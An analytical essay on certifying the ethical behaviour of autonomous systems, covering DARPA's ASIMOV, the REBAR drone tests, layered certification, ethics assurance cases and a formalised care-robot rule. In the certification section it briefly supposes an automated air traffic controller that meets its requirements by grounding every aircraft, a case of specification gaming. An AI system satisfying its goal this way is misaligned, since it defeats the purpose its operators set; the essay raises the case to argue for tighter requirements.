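### A drone that forgot the bystanders

According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* reports that the programme has two phases over 24 months. When DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the work, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

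The closest published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes Kitware, one of the seven contractors. DARPA funded the work, although the paper doesn't name ASIMOV. *REBAR* starts from five principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It divides these into 43 testable attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

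Diller and colleagues tested a simple drone program that searches for military targets and reports them, using 215 simulated configurations. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at leaving targets near civilians unmarked, even in easy configurations. They conclude that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. The failure isn't surprising, because the paper's listed conditions for engaging a target concern the drone's confidence in what it has detected and don't mention bystanders. The test was still useful, because a buyer who looked only at mission success would have missed the problem.

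A drone's score for a group of tests is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed. In the paper's example, the drone first passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. In a second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50. Its average is 40, but if it had passed every test in both runs at the same difficulties, its average would have been 30. The failure does lower a separate confidence figure from 100% to 83%, so quoting the score without that figure could make the worse drone look better.

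"Ethical difficulty" is also a loose name for part of what the team measures. In the vehicle-recognition example, difficulty depends on daylight, rain, fog and altitude, which affect how hard it is to see but not how hard it is to decide what is right. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't measure some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

### What a certifier needs to know

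Certification adds an independent body that determines whether a system complies with the rules. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) described certification for autonomous systems as at best in its "infancy", partly because it can be unclear whether the person or the machine was at fault. Farrell and colleagues still called the assurance of such systems unresolved in their June 2026 workshop report.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing a system into three layers so that certifiers can examine each with suitable methods:

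- Reactions: fast physical control, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level.
- Rules: what the system must do in normal situations, such as the Rules of the Air.
- Principles: how the system chooses when no rule fits or it may have to break one.

Rule R3′, the repaired rule about calling for help after a fall, belongs in the second layer. The ranking used to choose an aircraft's emergency landing site belongs in the third. The layers matter because a certifier may need to know why a system acted. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit because it has the wrong value for the limit, and one that speeds because it finds no other way to avoid a crash.

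They also ask regulators to specify more exactly which rules the system must obey, what it should achieve overall, what it must never do and how busy it will be. The last point rules out systems that meet their requirements without doing their job, such as an automated air traffic controller that keeps aircraft apart by grounding them all. The prohibitions need particular care, because standards written for people leave out things that no trained person would do.

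Where people need a licence for a job, Fisher and colleagues suggest using it as a source of requirements for a machine that takes over the job. For the care robot, an engineer could look at how carers learn to handle a refusal after a fall. A good carer would probably check whether the woman is confused or has hit her head before accepting her "no". R3′ omits this check and depends only on whether she is responsive and whether she assents.

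Fisher and colleagues considered it hopeless to expect existing software to turn existing standards into a complete formal specification. Language models have since made it easier to draft formal rules, but people still have to find the mistakes. Another approach is to derive a model from records of the system's past behaviour, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a certificate based on such a model covers only behaviour already observed. They also note that current certification tends to assume a fixed list of hazards that experts can identify in advance, which suits a machine in a fenced area better than a robot in a home.

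### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence such as a test result or a proof. Britain adopted such cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that shows the claims, the reasoning between them, the evidence and the context. The conclusion is always open to revision because new evidence can overturn it.

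Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers used this notation to break down the mission. They verified parts of the overall control system and the neural networks that interpret sonar images, and they checked their models with simulations, so the proofs were one of several kinds of evidence.

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. Their template's main claim is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

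The template has separate arguments for benefit, harm and human autonomy, which produce tables of who gains, who bears the risks and whose choices the system limits, respectively. An argument about justice then combines the three tables. The first step is to rule out unacceptable combinations, such as a group bearing risks and getting nothing in return, and the second is to check whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts and the people affected discuss what remains and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result. In the paper's example of a robot taxi service, they might agree only if the city publishes air-quality data and retrains the taxi drivers who lose work.

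A proof about R3′ would support some of these arguments much more than others.

| Argument | What a proof could contribute | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | the modelled robot calls in time | evidence that help actually arrives sooner |
| Harm | it calls for an unresponsive person | how often it misses a fall or calls for no reason |
| Autonomy | it holds back after a recorded refusal | how well it recognises refusals, and whether she knows what a refusal does |
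| Justice | very little | who pays, and whether it understands some accents worse than others |
| Transparency | files that others can check | an explanation she can follow |

Porter and colleagues leave responsibility to a separate argument that they have not written. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure several parts of the template, such as constraints on autonomy, and their only example is hypothetical. The word "reasonably" matters because it lets whoever runs the discussion dismiss an objection as unreasonable. Porter and colleagues recommend including the most vulnerable groups and having an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep powerful participants from taking over.

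### Six conditions

None of these sources gives a complete test for a checkable guarantee. The test below is drawn from their requirements and from what went wrong in the proofs and experiments above.

1. The developer writes out the property and traces it to an ethical concern through each proxy. Without this, a formula about fairness can turn out to require that every applicant be a woman who was refused a loan.
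2. The developer names the model and its version, since "the robot obeys the command" was true of one model of Care-O-bot and false of another.
3. The developer lists the assumptions about people and surroundings, and somebody measures or monitors each one.
4. Other people can rerun the proof, which requires the model, the formulas, the software version and the settings.
5. There is evidence that the people affected meant this, preferably from showing them what the rule allows as well as its wording.
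6. The developer states what happens after a violation and names a person who answers for it.

The fifth condition is separate because a robot could meet the first four and still follow a rule nobody wanted. The sixth is necessary because assumptions fail, and the resident then needs somebody to call.

### Rule R3′, written out in full

R3′ requires a call within four minutes of a fall, or no call for one minute if the woman is responsive and doesn't assent. To translate this into temporal logic, we need to know when the robot decides whether she has assented, but the rule doesn't specify a time. Nobody has asked her at the moment of the fall, and in the counterexample that Calinescu and colleagues give for the original rule, the robot registers her assent only after five minutes.

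Suppose the robot asks her at once and records the result 30 seconds after the fall. Let r mean that the result shows a response, and a that it shows assent. G[0,1] means "at every moment in the next minute". R3′ then has two parts:

G (fall ∧ (a ∨ ¬r) → F[0,4] call)

G (fall ∧ r ∧ ¬a → G[0,1] ¬call)

A full guarantee could read as follows, with invented details:

- Claim: version 2.1 of the robot's design satisfies both formulas. They are there to respect her autonomy without leaving her helpless, and recorded assent stands in for autonomy.
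- Assumptions about the robot and the flat: it detects every fall at once, it can drop any task and place a call within two minutes, and the call connects.
- Assumptions about people: she can hear the question, a response and a "yes" or "no" are what they seem, and nobody else is lying on the floor.
- Proof: anyone can download the files and repeat the check.
- Meaning: the resident has seen what the robot does in four situations, including a refusal followed by a call two minutes later, and has approved each.
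- Violation: if the robot hasn't placed a required call by minute 3, it alerts the nurse on duty. A named manager investigates every missed deadline and every call made against a refusal.

Most of this does not exist for R3′. Calinescu and colleagues do not claim to have certified their prototype, so the gaps in the next table are work still to be done.

| Condition | Design | Deployment | Execution |
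|---|---|---|---|
| Traced property | partly met: the path from autonomy to assent is recorded, but the rule doesn't fix when to read her answer | missing: a check that "assent" and "emergency support" fit this home | missing: the runtime rule, as described, omits whether she is responsive |
| Named model | missing: the published example is a faulty design, checked against the old rule | missing: proof that the installed version matches the model | missing: a new check after each update |
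| Assumptions | missing: a full list | missing: trials in the flat | missing: a monitor for each one that can change |
| Repeatable proof | missing: the tools exist, but the paper reports no proof for R3′ | missing: a check with the local settings | missing: logs that others can replay |
| What people meant | partly met: users and carers helped choose the tasks | missing: the resident's own view | missing: a way for her to object |
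| Response and responsible person | missing | missing: a name and a telephone number | missing: a record of what they did |

At the design stage, an engineer would also have to recheck the smoke alarm case. Shortening the ban on calls to one minute removed the conflict when the alarm follows the fall. But suppose the alarm comes first, at minute 0, so rule R2 requires a call by minute 2. The robot hasn't called yet when the woman falls at minute 1.5 and refuses help. R3′ now forbids a call until minute 2.5, so the robot has to break one of the rules. It can avoid this conflict by always making the fire call within the first minute unless a ban is already in force. Alternatively, the group that wrote the rules could add an exception for fire to R3′.

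At deployment, the company can test the proof's assumptions. Suppose the robot misses at most 2% of falls, misreads at most 1% of answers and fails to connect at most 0.5% of calls. If the proof is correct and the other assumptions hold, the robot breaks the rule after at most 3.5% of falls. To support each of those three limits separately with 95% confidence, the company would need about 150, 300 and 600 independent trials without a failure. It can run them in test flats with volunteers of different ages and voices. The installer can then run a few in the resident's own flat, especially in the bathroom. One of those should include a visitor lying on the floor with headphones on, because the robot might mistake him for an unresponsive patient and call an ambulance.

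A runtime monitor that reads only the robot's own records misses every fall that the robot missed. The company therefore needs another source of information, such as a weekly call from the nurse or an emergency button that works without the robot. Luckcuck suggests pairing design-time work on ethical hazards with an "ethical black box", which records what the robot sensed and its internal state so that investigators can check its decisions after a failure. A recorder in a bedroom would also need limits on who may access its recordings.

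### Does a proof claim too much?

One objection to such guarantees is that "mathematically proved" sounds final, and people will remember the phrase long after they have forgotten the proof's assumptions. Managers may stop looking for problems, and a resident may feel foolish for complaining about a robot that has been proved right.

Assurance cases have already failed in a similar way. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The safety case's length and detail made it look reliable. Porter and colleagues warn of a related problem with transparency, in which a developer distracts people by giving them too much information. Readers of a list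 of 60 assumptions could likewise miss the one that matters.

The defense of the nurse's contract also works as a reply here, because people can object to what somebody has written down. A promise such as "our robot respects your wishes" gives the resident nothing to object to until something goes wrong. If the company says that the robot will not call for one minute after she refuses help, she can say that one minute is too short, and her doctor can ask what happens if she has hit her head.

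This reply is convincing where somebody has the time, knowledge and power to use the information. A regulator with access to the files has all three. A resident may have none, so she would need an independent adviser and a right to have the rule changed or the robot removed.

The objection is therefore strongest against the way companies might advertise proofs. A regulator could partly address it by requiring any public claim of verification to state, in one sentence, what the robot does and the main condition that nobody has yet checked. For R3′, if somebody completes the proof before the trials, the claim could be: "If the robot notices that you have fallen and you don't respond, it will call for help within four minutes, but we have not tested how often it notices."
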